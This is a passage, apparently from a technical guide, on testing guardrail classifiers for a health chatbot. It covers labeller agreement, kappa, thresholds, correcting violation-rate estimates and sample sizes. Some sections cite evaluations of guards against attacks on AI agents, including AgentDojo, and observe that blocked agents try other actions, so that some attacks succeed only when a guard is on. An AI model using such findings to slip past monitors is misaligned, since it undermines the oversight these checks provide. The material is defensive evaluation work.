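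Labellers need practice before they start. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, Van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026) studied yes-or-no questions about how well scientific papers report their methods. Before labelling new papers, an expert labelled five that others had already labelled and compared the answers.

People should label the chatbot's rule B (is the dose for a particular person?) on replies that state a prescription dose. If most replies in the sample contain no dose, the labellers will all mark those "not applicable" and will seem to agree about B when they have hardly used it. Rule C needs no labellers, since a developer can compare the code's answer with the account record.

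The developer should calculate agreement before the labellers discuss anything, because they will agree on almost everything afterwards. When the labellers settle a dispute, they should write down its cause, such as a misread reply or a rule with two reasonable readings. These problems need different fixes, so recording only the majority vote loses useful information.

The last step needs fresh replies, which Mu and colleagues did not use when they tested their grader. Even a new test set stops being fresh once a developer rewords a rule to fix the classifier's mistakes on it.

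### Why rules and verdicts both need testing

Wrong answers can cancel within a clause as well as between clauses. Suppose the chatbot tells a user, "Some websites say to stop these tablets, but that's bad advice. Your doctor can tell you more about how they work." The reply neither advises stopping nor tells her to consult the prescriber before any change, so the gold answers to D and E are both no. A classifier will answer yes to D if it mistakes the quoted advice for the chatbot's own, and yes to E if it accepts any mention of a doctor. The stopping clause is "D and not E", so if it makes both errors, they cancel and the reply correctly passes.

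A developer who tested only verdicts might later improve E so that a passing mention of a doctor no longer counts. With E fixed, its error would no longer cancel the error on D, and the classifier would start flagging harmless replies.

Testing the rules alone isn't enough either. Some wrong answers don't change the final result, such as an error on E when the answer to D is correctly no. Every rule could also be answered correctly while the formula contained a mistake or the policy left something out. Three comparisons separate these problems.

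| Comparison | What a mismatch suggests |
|---|---|
| The classifier's answer to a rule, and the gold answer | The check is faulty |
| The formula applied to the gold answers, and a reviewer's reading of the three clauses | The formula is wrong |
| The formula applied to the gold answers, and a clinician's opinion of whether the reply is safe | The policy has a coverage gap, or a clause is too strict |

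The clinician should give that opinion without answering the rules first. Someone who knows the formula may adjust an answer to get the verdict they prefer.

### What 97% agreement can hide

Suppose the developer tests the combined verdict on 1,000 replies, 50 of which are violations according to the gold labels. The classifier flags 60 replies, 40 of them correctly.

| | Violation | Compliant | Total |
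|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The classifier matches the gold labels on 40 + 930 = 970 replies, or 97%. But its recall is 80% (40 of 50), and its precision is 67% (40 of 60). A classifier that never flagged anything would match the gold labels 95% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, subtracts the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

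κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.97, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the classifier had flagged 6% of replies without regard to their content. By chance, both would call a reply a violation 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.003 of the time, and both would call it compliant 0.94 × 0.95 = 0.893 of the time. That makes pₑ 0.896, so

κ = (0.97 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896) = 0.71.

The classifier that never flags anything has a kappa of zero. If half of the replies were violations and the classifier flagged half, 97% agreement would give a kappa of 0.94. Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the classifier, so a kappa from hard cases can't be compared directly with one from random traffic.

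Raw agreement also doesn't reveal which mistakes the classifier makes. Each of these classifiers makes 30 mistakes on the same 1,000 replies, so each has 97% agreement:

| Violations caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 50 | 0 | 40% | 100% | 0.56 |
| 40 of 50 | 20 | 80% | 67% | 0.71 |
| 50 of 50 | 30 | 100% | 62.5% | 0.75 |

Kappa separates these three, but it stays the same if the classifier's labels and the gold labels are swapped. If the gold labels had contained 60 violations and the classifier had flagged 50, with the same 40 in common, kappa would still be 0.71 but recall would fall to 67%. On a widely used scale, any kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial". That rating doesn't show whether a health company can accept missing one violation in five, so the company also needs recall and the false-alarm rate.

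Even the recall figure is imprecise, because it is based on only 50 violations. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%.

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of high agreement with a much lower kappa. The researchers studied AI systems that search the web, and used a language model to judge whether two consecutive searches were the same search in different words. Three of the researchers labelled a sample by hand. On 102 pairs, the model matched their majority vote 97% of the time, but kappa was 0.65.

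The gap arose because repeated searches were rare. In the whole study, the model labelled only 9% of pairs "same". The two figures imply that the model and the majority agreed on "same" for just three of the 102 pairs and disagreed on three others, so changing one label could have moved kappa to about 0.5 or 0.8. The people had also disagreed with each other about the three disputed pairs, one of which depended on whether "film" and "short film" mean the same thing. The result is reasonable evidence that the model recognises different searches, but very little evidence about how well it recognises repeats.

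### When a classifier agrees as well as another person

People disagree with each other, so nobody should expect a classifier to match every label. A common standard is that it should agree with people about as often as they agree with each other.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard to a test of whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment. The test uses nine requirements, such as not flattering users and not claiming a human life. Claude Opus 4.6 judges whether a reply breaks a given requirement. To validate these judgments, six members of the research group labelled 90 replies, with two people labelling each one.

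| | Comparisons | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and person | 180 | 86.7% | 0.71 |
| Person and person | 90 | 88.9% | 0.76 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but its agreement varied from person to person. Two people labelled the same 30 replies. The judge agreed with one of them 90% of the time (kappa 0.77) and with the other 76.7% (kappa 0.43), so a team with only the second person's labels would have rated the judge much lower.

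The nine requirements also differed. Because some had contributed few of the 90 replies, Huang and colleagues ran a second study with 20 new replies for each. Agreement between people was 86.7% (kappa 0.73), and the judge agreed with them 82.2% of the time (0.65). These are some of the results:

| Requirement | Person and person | Judge and person |
|---|---|---|
| Not inventing a personal life | 95.0% | 97.5% |
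| Not expressing emotions | 85.0% | 92.5% |
| Not using hooks to prolong the conversation | 95.0% | 82.5% |
| Not deferring to the user's mistaken claims | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| Not flattering the user | 90.0% | 70.0% |

People mostly agreed with each other about flattery, but the judge often disagreed with them. The pooled figures from the first study did not show this. This is a good reason to test each rule, though 20 replies per requirement is a small sample.

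A small gap in agreement can also correspond to a large gap in errors. If people's errors are independent and equally frequent, people who agree with each other on 90% of the flattery cases are each right about 95% of the time. A judge that agrees with them on only 70% of those cases is right about 72% of the time, so it makes errors on 28% of cases, over five times as often as a person. The same calculation on the first study's pooled figures gives error rates of about 8% for the judge and 6% for people.

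That calculation assumes people don't make the same mistakes. If they do, their agreement makes them look more reliable than they are. Two labellers with no medical training might both pass the chest reply because it includes a disclaimer and mentions a doctor. A classifier that also passed it would be rated "as good as another human" despite missing a possible heart attack, so for F the classifier should be compared with clinicians.

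A classifier with the same error rate as a person can still do more harm, because one model usually checks every reply. If one of ten labellers forgets that pausing a medicine counts as stopping it, about a tenth of the replies that involve pausing will be mislabelled, but a model that makes the same mistake will mislabel all of them.

How accurate a classifier needs to be also depends on its purpose. GPT-5.4 did worse as a judge in the second study, agreeing with people on only 71.7% of comparisons (kappa 0.44). But when Huang and colleagues used it to rank 26 chatbots by how often they broke the requirements, the order barely changed. Errors on single replies can average out over thousands of replies. A guardrail has to decide about one reply at a time, so it may need a more accurate judge than a ranking does.

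As the earlier results on stable verdicts suggested, repeating a test on the same model doesn't show whether its verdicts are right. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured consistency separately from agreement with people. Two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers.

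| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average amount by which it overrated answers | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The more consistent model was further from the human scores. Disagreement among the people can't explain this, since their scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other. The evidence comes from two small, older models scoring the output of an even older one, GPT-2. A 0–100 scale is also harder to use than a yes-or-no rule. Stronger models would probably agree with people more often, but the study shows that a developer can't use consistency across repeat runs in place of human labels.

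### Using disagreements to fix the wording

When a classifier and a person disagree about a rule, the rule may be at fault. Van der Kuil and colleagues tested this with a checklist of 21 yes-or-no questions for studies that group people by how they change over time. They compared five language models' answers with expert labels on 38 studies of post-traumatic stress, looked for patterns in the disagreements, and revised the questions with advice from eight experts.

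One question was whether a paper reported the number of people in each group "for all models tested", meaning every statistical model the researchers tried. The language models often answered yes after finding the numbers for one or two statistical models, while experts answered yes only if the paper gave them for every one. The revised checklist splits this into one question about the final statistical model and another about all of them. A question about the "distribution" of the data was also vague, and now lists the kinds of test that count.

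Another question asked for a plot for each statistical model. The language models matched the expert labels here only about 10% of the time, far less often than random guessing usually would. They consistently accepted a single plot where the experts required one for each. Agreement this far below chance usually means that the two sides are interpreting the question differently.

Agreement was clearly higher after the revision. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two labellers, covers the five models and the expert together.

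| | Original checklist | Revised checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa, post-traumatic stress | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Fleiss' kappa, school achievement | – | 0.60 |
| Fleiss' kappa, teenage delinquency | – | 0.61 |
| Cohen's kappa between each model and the expert, post-traumatic stress | 0.31–0.52 | 0.42–0.73 |

Better wording is only part of the reason the average rose. Van der Kuil and colleagues also dropped the question about plots and three others with similar problems, which would have raised the average even with every other question unchanged. For the post-traumatic stress studies, they converted the old expert labels to fit the new questions instead of asking experts to label the papers again. The other two topics have new labels but no results for the original checklist. The study therefore supports reading disagreements to find bad questions, but it doesn't show how much rewording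 alone achieved.

A guardrail developer is less free to drop a difficult question. If people can't agree on whether a reply directs the user to emergency services (G), removing G would raise average agreement, but the emergency clause would no longer separate good replies from dangerous ones. The developer has to reword or split the question instead.

Suppose labellers disagree about E on 12 of 60 replies, and 9 of those replies say to "check with a pharmacist". These nine disagreements come from E's definition, which covers whoever prescribed the medicine or now manages the treatment. Some labellers think that includes the pharmacist who dispenses it. The clinicians can settle all nine by adding one sentence to the definition. They then need to relabel the affected replies and test the new wording on replies that didn't prompt the change.

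### Letting a model do the labelling

Berlin and Swanda argue that, for some policies, people shouldn't produce the gold labels. A short definition of harassment leaves many borderline cases open, so each labeller falls back on their own idea of the word. A definition that settles those cases is very long. Cisco's has over 300 lines, including required elements, exclusions, worked examples and past rulings. People can't keep all of this in mind, so they rely on intuition again, but a language model can reread the whole document for each conversation. Berlin and Swanda therefore have people decide what the category means and models apply the definition.

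Claude Opus 4.6 and five other models labelled real conversations for harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime, first with a one-paragraph definition and then with the long one. Agreement improved most between Opus and GPT-5.4 Mini on whether a user intended harassment. Their disagreements fell from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 conversations, a factor of about 57. Most improvements were much smaller. For example, disagreements between Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro on hateful content fell only from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000.

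The low base rate makes these figures hard to interpret, as it did with the 97% agreement. Two models that each flag 2 conversations in 1,000 can't disagree on more than 4, even if they never flag the same one. Berlin and Swanda credit much of the improvement to explicit exclusions, such as fiction with no real target. Exclusions make models flag less, which leaves less room for disagreement. Either kappa or the share of flagged conversations that both models flagged would show how much they agreed about which conversations were harassment.

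Berlin and Swanda also compared three people with three models on 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Both groups used the long definitions. The table shows how often each group was not unanimous about the user's intent.

| Category | People, per 1,000 | Models, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

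The difference is about two conversations for harassment and about 85 for non-violent crime. A single misunderstanding about piracy could explain nearly all of the 85. The definition lists piracy as a crime, but three of the four annotators didn't flag the roughly 100 requests similar to "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?" Some annotators also assigned a conversation to one category and ignored the others, while the models judged each category separately.

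Berlin and Swanda accept that better training would probably fix some of the annotators' mistakes, but say that definitions change too often to retrain everyone. They didn't test another obvious remedy, asking people narrower questions. Someone who forgets line 200 of a definition could still answer "Does the user ask for copyrighted material without paying for it?" Their results are good evidence against giving people a 300-line document, but weaker evidence against having them apply short rules.

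Models can also agree with each other and still be wrong, because they can share a bias or all apply the same bad definition. In Tiwari's study, the two models' scores correlated more with each other (0.531) than either did with people's scores. Cisco's first definition of harassment excluded political criticism of public figures. On HarmBench, labels based on it missed 65% of harassment, including 17 requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. After several revisions, the miss rate was still 48%. A panel of models could have agreed unanimously on many of those wrong labels.

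The long definition of hate speech also had a coverage gap. It banned glorifying hatred but didn't mention denying a genocide, so it was unclear whether it covered a request for an article claiming that the Armenian death toll was "grossly inflated". Only one of four annotators flagged that request. In this case, a person who ignored the definition and used their own judgment might have served its purpose better than a model that followed it.

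The 300-line document did not remove the need for judgment either. The three strongest models still disagreed 191 times on the real conversations. Berlin and Swanda read a sample of these disagreements and found most of them ambiguous. Each model cited a different part of the document, and a person could choose between these readings only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user.

The method also needs a capable model. With the long definition, GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with Opus far more often than the larger models did, and in 93% of those disagreements Nano had flagged the conversation and Opus had not. Nano tended to flag conversations for harmful words without applying the exclusions. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard did better, disagreeing with Opus on fewer than 3 conversations in 1,000 in every category, even though OpenAI's guide recommends much shorter policies.

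For the health chatbot, strong models could label thousands of replies under the clinicians' full definitions, and people could label a few hundred of the same replies to check the models' labels. A label is probably safe to use when the models and the people agree. If the models agree with each other but not with the people, a clinician needs to review the reply, because either side could be wrong.

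### Mistakes and differences in values

Some disagreements are errors. One of Cisco's annotators didn't apply the drug-crime label to a request for instructions to make nitazene, a synthetic opioid, apparently because they mistook the drug for a chemical weapon. Explaining what nitazene is should settle the disagreement.

Other disagreements would remain even after further explanation. Two people could agree that a chatbot flattered a user but disagree about whether that was wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements reflect "normative choices that not everyone shares", and that a violation marks behaviour that is linked to risk but may not have harmed the user. They treat each requirement as a default that an informed adult can override, for instance by asking for role-play.

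A developer can often tell a labelling mistake from a disagreement about the policy by asking each labeller to point to the words that decided their answer. If one of them missed a sentence in the reply or an exclusion in the rule, that labeller made a mistake. If they point to the same words and still disagree about whether the chatbot should be allowed to write them, more training won't help, and whoever is responsible for the policy has to choose. If the developer took a majority vote instead, that choice would be made without anyone noticing.

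Berlin and Swanda's approach is prescriptive, meaning labellers apply the company's view even if they don't share it. Other researchers treat differences between labellers as information worth keeping, and some train models to predict each person's label separately. A guardrail has to block a reply or let it through, so it needs one answer. But the company can still keep the original labels to identify contested replies, which it might send to a person or judge by a different threshold.

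Overall agreement can hide a split between groups. Suppose ten pharmacists and ten patients label whether each of 100 replies is needlessly frightening. Two pharmacists agree on 92% of replies on average, and two patients on 90%, but a pharmacist and a patient agree on only 70%. The average across all pairs is about 80%, which looks like random disagreement. If the company had asked only pharmacists, it would have seen 92% agreement and thought the rule was clear.

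The developer should therefore calculate agreement within and between the groups that the policy affects. The validation studies described here can't be used for this, because the labellers for *EUDAIMONIA* all belonged to one research group, and Stojanovska and colleagues labelled their own data. This limitation matters more for deciding whether praise is excessive than for deciding whether two searches are the same. Huang and colleagues warn that their labels, which cover only English conversations, may not carry over to other languages and cultures.

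Narrow rules can shift a dispute about values from the labelling to the writing of the rules, so that it doesn't appear in the labels. Labellers who follow the clinicians' longer list of emergency symptoms will all answer yes to F for the chest reply, and kappa could be perfect. But the clinicians may have disagreed about how many unnecessary hospital visits are worth one heart attack caught early, and settled it only when one of them gave way in a meeting.

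## Estimating violation rates and setting thresholds

Labelled replies show how well a classifier works at one threshold. The company still has to decide whether that threshold is right and estimate how often the chatbot breaks its policy in unlabelled traffic.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Suppose the company decides that letting one bad reply through is as costly as blocking 20 acceptable ones. If a reply has a probability p of breaking the policy, letting it through has an expected cost of 20p, and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Blocking is cheaper when p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. In general, the threshold is

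cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

The earlier reply about a prescription dose scored 0.648, far above 4.8%. A threshold of 0.7 made sense only if a false alarm was more than twice as bad as a miss.

The formula needs accurate probabilities, which many classifiers' scores aren't. A developer can instead try several thresholds on labelled replies and add up the penalties for errors at each one. The recall and false-alarm rates below are invented. The counts assume 10,000 replies, 200 of them violations, and the totals use a penalty of 1 for each false alarm.

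| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 20 | Total cost if a miss costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 60% | 0.5% | 80 | 49 | 1,649 | 449 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 2.1% | 40 | 206 | 1,006 | 406 |
| 0.3 | 90% | 5% | 20 | 490 | 890 | 590 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 15% | 6 | 1,470 | 1,590 | 1,500 |

The best threshold is 0.3 if a miss has a weight of 20 and 0.5 if it has a weight of 5. The best threshold also depends on the base rate. If only 50 of the 10,000 replies were violations, 0.5 would be best even with a weight of 20, because there would be fewer misses to prevent and slightly more compliant replies to block by mistake.

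A company that can't quantify the harm of a miss may prefer to limit the miss rate. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses a method that scores n known violations, then multiplies n + 1 by the permitted miss rate and rounds down to a whole number k. The threshold is the kth lowest score. If k is zero, there are too few violations to set a threshold, and the guardrail has to block everything. A 5% limit requires at least 19 known violations.

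Ray tried this with 23 models on AgentDojo, a test of attacks on AI agents. Each half of the data had only about 17 violations, so at a 5% limit on missed violations, all 23 had to block everything. At a 10% limit, Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests.

Aiming for perfect recall can be just as harmful. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) lowered the threshold of a small toxicity classifier from 0.48 to 0.13 so that it caught all 100 toxic prompts in a test, up from 86. Its precision fell from 93% to 63%. Half of the test prompts were toxic, so these figures imply that the false-alarm rate rose from 6% to 59%. If only 2% of prompts were toxic, about 3% of flags at the lower threshold would be correct.

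These calculations also assume that blocking has no later effects. Ray adds a term for these effects, because an agent that can't take one action will try another. In 389 pairs of runs with and without a guard, a strict guard stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 other attacks succeeded only when the guard was on. A more lenient guard stopped 29, but 22 others succeeded only when it was on. A health chatbot that rewrites blocked replies could have the same problem, so the company should test a threshold in the running product as well as on stored replies.

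### Setting thresholds for the whole policy

Suppose the health chatbot's guardrail blocks too many acceptable replies, so the developer raises every rule's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. This makes "yes" rarer for A, B, D and F, which reduces flags. But E (does the reply say to consult the prescriber?) and G (does it direct the user to emergency services?) come after "not" in the formula, so fewer "yes" answers to them mean more flags. A reply that scores 0.95 on D and 0.6 on E passes at the old threshold but breaks the stopping clause at the new one. To reduce false alarms, the developer would have to lower the thresholds for E and G.

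Setting a threshold for each clause avoids that mistake but can still miss a target set for the overall verdict. If the company wants to flag at most 2% of compliant replies and sets each of the three clause checks to a 2% false-alarm rate, the combined rate could be as high as 6%, by the same arithmetic as the bounds on joint compliance. Setting each check to 0.67% guarantees the target. But if the checks tend to raise false alarms on the same replies, the combined rate will be well below 2%, and the company will have given up more recall than the target required.

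Recall has the same problem within a clause, because the dose check needs the right answers to both A and B.

The target should therefore apply to the verdict. The developer can still set a different threshold for each clause, since missing an emergency does more harm than missing a dose, but should choose the three thresholds together by comparing the verdicts they produce on labelled replies. With five candidate thresholds per clause, there are 125 combinations to try. If the labelled set has only 50 violations, the best combination may have scored best by chance, so the developer should check it on fresh replies.

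To keep the risk of any miss in a ten-reply conversation below 10%, a developer could limit each reply's miss rate to 1%. Ray's method requires at least 99 known violations for that limit. Ray shows that a developer who calibrates on whole conversations doesn't need to divide the limit by ten, if the test conversations are representative of real ones.

### From the flagged rate to the true rate

In live traffic, the company knows only how many replies the classifier flags. Some of those flags are false alarms, and some violations have no flag. If r is recall, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate, the flagged rate q is

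q = rb + f(1 − b).

The first term is the violations that the classifier catches, and the second is the compliant replies that it flags by mistake. Solving for b gives

b = (q − f) / (r − f).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models' answers.

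In the test on 1,000 labelled replies, the chatbot's classifier had 80% recall and a 2.1% false-alarm rate. Suppose it now flags 4% of 100,000 new replies. The true violation rate is then

(0.04 − 0.021) / (0.80 − 0.021) = 0.024, or about 2.4%.

The classifier catches 80% of those violations, and the ones it catches make up about 1.95% of all replies. Since it flags 4% of replies, its precision is about 49%. Precision was 67% in the labelled test, where violations were more common.

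The correction allows the base rate to change but assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. Those rates must also be measured on the same unit as the flagged rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which tested model judges on agents that handle transactions, measured recall for patterns of failure, at about 20%, but measured the flagged rate for single turns. It therefore treats its corrected figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude. On one batch the judge flagged nothing, so no formula could recover a violation rate.

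If the flagged rate is below the false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number, and researchers usually report zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this after using a model to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. The model had wrongly labelled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, so any flagged rate under 3.2% became zero. But with only three errors, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 1% to 9%, so a flagged rate of 5% could mean that a few per cent of pairs were similar or that none were.

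Replacing negative estimates with zero also biases the results upward, because it raises only estimates that are too low. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found in simulations that the correction overestimated infection rates when the true rate was 5% or less and the test's false-alarm rate was 5% or more. Most violation rates that guardrail developers care about are also 5% or less.

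### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The recall figure came from only 50 violations. Its 95% interval runs from 67% to 89%, and the formula gives violation rates of 2.9% and 2.2% at those two values. The false-alarm rate came from a larger sample, with 20 errors on 950 compliant replies. Its interval is narrower, about 1.4% to 3.2%, but the resulting violation rates range more widely, from 3.3% down to 1.0%. A small error in the false-alarm rate has more effect because that rate applies to nearly every reply.

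Lee and colleagues give an interval that combines all the sources of error. For the chatbot, it runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%. Uncertainty in the false-alarm rate contributes roughly nine-tenths of the variance, and the 100,000 new replies contribute under 2%. Running the classifier on a million replies would therefore barely narrow the interval, but labelling more old replies would help. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a best mix here of about 14 compliant replies for each violation. A developer who collects mostly violations will improve the recall estimate but learn little about the violation rate.

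The interval also widens as recall and the false-alarm rate get closer, because the formula divides by their difference. For the chatbot, the difference is 0.78. If it were 0.2, any error in the flagged rate or the false-alarm rate would affect the estimate about four times as much.

The correction lets people reuse old labels, but with violations this rare, it may be better not to use it. If people labelled 1,000 randomly chosen new replies, the margin of error on a 2.4% violation rate would be about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.2 for the corrected estimate. Lee and colleagues find that a corrected judge has its greatest advantage over human labelling when the rate is near 50%. Even then, the judge must be accurate enough to have any advantage, and none of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons from Chatbot Arena was.

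### Combining new human labels with the classifier

A company that does label new replies can still use the classifier to help estimate the violation rate. Prediction-powered inference starts with the rate at which the classifier flags replies in a large set. People then label a small random sample of the same traffic, and the company subtracts the amount by which the classifier's flagged rate was too high in that sample.

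Suppose people label 1,000 of the new replies and find 25 violations, while the classifier flags 42 of the same replies. The classifier has overcounted by 17 in 1,000, or 1.7 percentage points. It flags 4.0% of the other replies, so the estimated violation rate is 4.0 − 1.7 = 2.3%.

A refined version, PPI++, controls how much weight the classifier gets:

estimate = violation rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate overall − flagged rate in the sample).

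Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the classifier. For this classifier the best value is about 0.48, which gives 2.5 + 0.48 × (4.0 − 4.2) = 2.4%. The estimate comes down a little because the sample contained slightly more flagged replies than usual.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for these methods. For the chatbot, with a true violation rate of 2.4%, they give the following margins.

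| Method | Human labels | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1,000 old replies | ±1.2 |
| People only | 1,000 new replies | ±1.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1,000 new replies | ±1.0 |
| PPI++ | 1,000 new replies | ±0.8 |

Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. But here the original version of prediction-powered inference is no better than ignoring the classifier, because the classifier's false alarms add about as much noise as its correct flags remove. A later version, PPI++, makes 1,000 labels as useful as about 1,600 labels without the classifier.

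The labelled sample has to come from the traffic the company wants to measure. The old test had 50 violations in 1,000 replies and the classifier flagged 60, so it overcounted by only 1.0 percentage point. Subtracting that from the new flagged rate would give 3.0% instead of 2.4%. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased in this way whenever the base rate changes, while the Rogan–Gladen correction does not.

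Researchers have mostly used these methods to compare chatbots. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) estimated how often people prefer one chatbot to another, with GPT-5.2 as an additional judge. GPT-5.2 agreed with people only 68% of the time, so the researchers trained a second classifier to predict which of its judgments people would share. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extended the approach to rankings in which earlier votes determine which chatbots people compare next. A guardrail team could similarly ask people to label the replies that are hardest for the classifier, but it would need a version of the method that corrects for the uneven sampling.

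Sometimes the company only needs to know whether the violation rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert that limit into a limit on the flagged rate, then lower it to allow for errors in the measured recall and false-alarm rate. For the chatbot, a 1% violation rate corresponds to a flagged rate of 2.9%. The allowance for error lowers this to 2.1%, so the chatbot passes only if the classifier flags fewer than 2.1% of its replies. The classifier's false-alarm rate is about that high, so even a chatbot that never broke its policy might fail. To show that violations are below 1%, the company will need people to read replies.

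### How many clean replies are enough

Suppose people label a random sample of replies correctly and find no violations. If the true violation rate were 1%, the chance of finding none in n replies would be 0.99ⁿ. That chance first falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 clean replies show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

The test allows no violations in 299 replies, so a chatbot with a violation rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would pass 74% of the time. To allow one violation, a company needs 473 replies and must choose that number in advance. If it starts with 299, finds a violation and then keeps adding replies until the result looks good, it no longer has 95% confidence. If it fixes the chatbot, it can't count the old replies towards the new version's test.

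If labellers miss 20% of violations, the company needs a larger sample of 373 apparently clean replies. The same arithmetic applies to a test that reduces the reading by having the classifier screen the replies and people check only those it flags. With 80% recall, 373 replies are enough if none of the flagged ones is a real violation, and people would read only about eight. If recall is really 67%, the test needs 446 replies. The result depends heavily on the recall figure, but the false-alarm rate no longer affects it because people correct the false alarms.

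Now suppose the policy has ten clauses and a different team tests each one. To keep the total below 1%, the company could limit each clause to 0.1%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 2,995 clean replies per clause, since 0.999ⁿ falls much more slowly than 0.99ⁿ. But if each of the ten claims has a 5% risk of error, the risk that at least one is wrong could be up to 50%. To have 95% confidence in all ten, the company can allow each a risk of only 0.5%, which takes 5,296 clean replies per clause.

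| Test | Replies | Answers from labellers | What a clean result shows with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same replies, all ten clauses | 299 | 2,990 | Fewer than 1% of replies break any clause |
| Separate replies for each clause | 29,950 | 29,950 | Any one clause, taken alone, has a violation rate below 0.1% |
| Separate replies for each clause, with a stricter standard | 52,960 | 52,960 | All ten clauses have violation rates below 0.1% |

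Grading the same replies on every clause takes less work because it directly measures how often replies comply with all the clauses, so the company doesn't have to divide the 1% between clauses or the permitted risk of error between claims.

The separate tests need so many answers partly because they limit each clause's violation rate, not just the total. If the company cares only about the total, it can check each of the ten clauses on its own independent sample of 300 replies, as long as it finds no violations. If the ten violation rates added up to 1% or more, the chance of 3,000 clean answers would be at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. This takes about as many answers as grading 299 replies on all ten clauses, but labellers have to read about ten times as many replies.

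Separate tests are still useful for clauses that rarely apply. If 5% of replies go to users with emergency symptoms, a random sample of 299 replies includes about 15 of them. Fifteen clean replies are consistent with a chatbot that fails in up to 18% of emergencies. To show that it fails in fewer than 1%, the company needs 299 clean replies to emergencies, and would have to sample nearly 6,000 replies at random to get them. Searching for conversations about emergencies or having clinicians write some would be quicker, although the clinicians' cases may be easier or harder than real ones.

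### Formal verification

Kezins and colleagues tried to prove that a classifier would catch every case of a certain kind, which cannot be done by testing a sample. They trained three toxicity classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Each converts a prompt into a long list of numbers, and a final layer turns that list into a score.

The researchers drew a multidimensional box around the lists for 10,000 toxic prompts. Because the final layer adds up weighted numbers, the lowest score in the box is at one corner and is easy to calculate. If that score is above the threshold, the final layer must flag everything in the box. For all three classifiers, the lowest score was below the threshold, both in this box and in smaller boxes around clusters of prompts.

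The large box was bound to fail, because a box fails if it contains even one prompt that the classifier misses, and some of the 10,000 toxic prompts scored as low as 0.002. The Llama classifier had caught all 100 toxic prompts in its ordinary test but missed some in this larger set. Ordinary testing on the larger set would also have revealed those misses.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted a probability distribution to the toxic prompts and calculated how much of it each classifier would flag. GPT-2 would flag 90%, Llama 80% and BERT 55%, or 100% for BERT at the lower threshold of 0.13. These figures depend on how well the distribution fits. The work covers only toxicity. It also covers only the final layer, so it can't show that the rest of the model converts a new toxic prompt into numbers like those of the known ones.

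Proofs are more practical for the parts of a guardrail that are written in code. Ray proves that a guard can exactly enforce rules such as a daily limit on payments to one person, if it can look up every fact it needs. In the health chatbot, such a proof covers the account lookup and the combination logic, but not a model's judgment of whether a reply advises stopping a medicine.

### Good results that don't transfer

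Ray also tested Llama Guard 3 on two sets of cases for AI agents. On 60 tool calls that Ray had put together, it caught 85% of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of acceptable actions. On AgentDojo, it caught 54% of violations and wrongly blocked 10% of acceptable actions.

The samples are small. AgentDojo had 35 violations and 97 acceptable requests, so the interval for the 54% runs from about 38% to 70%. The test also gave the classifier only the text of each instruction, not its source. A request to send money can be fine from the user but an attack from a web page. Ray's explanation is that Llama Guard's categories of harmful content cover only some of the ways an agent can break a policy.

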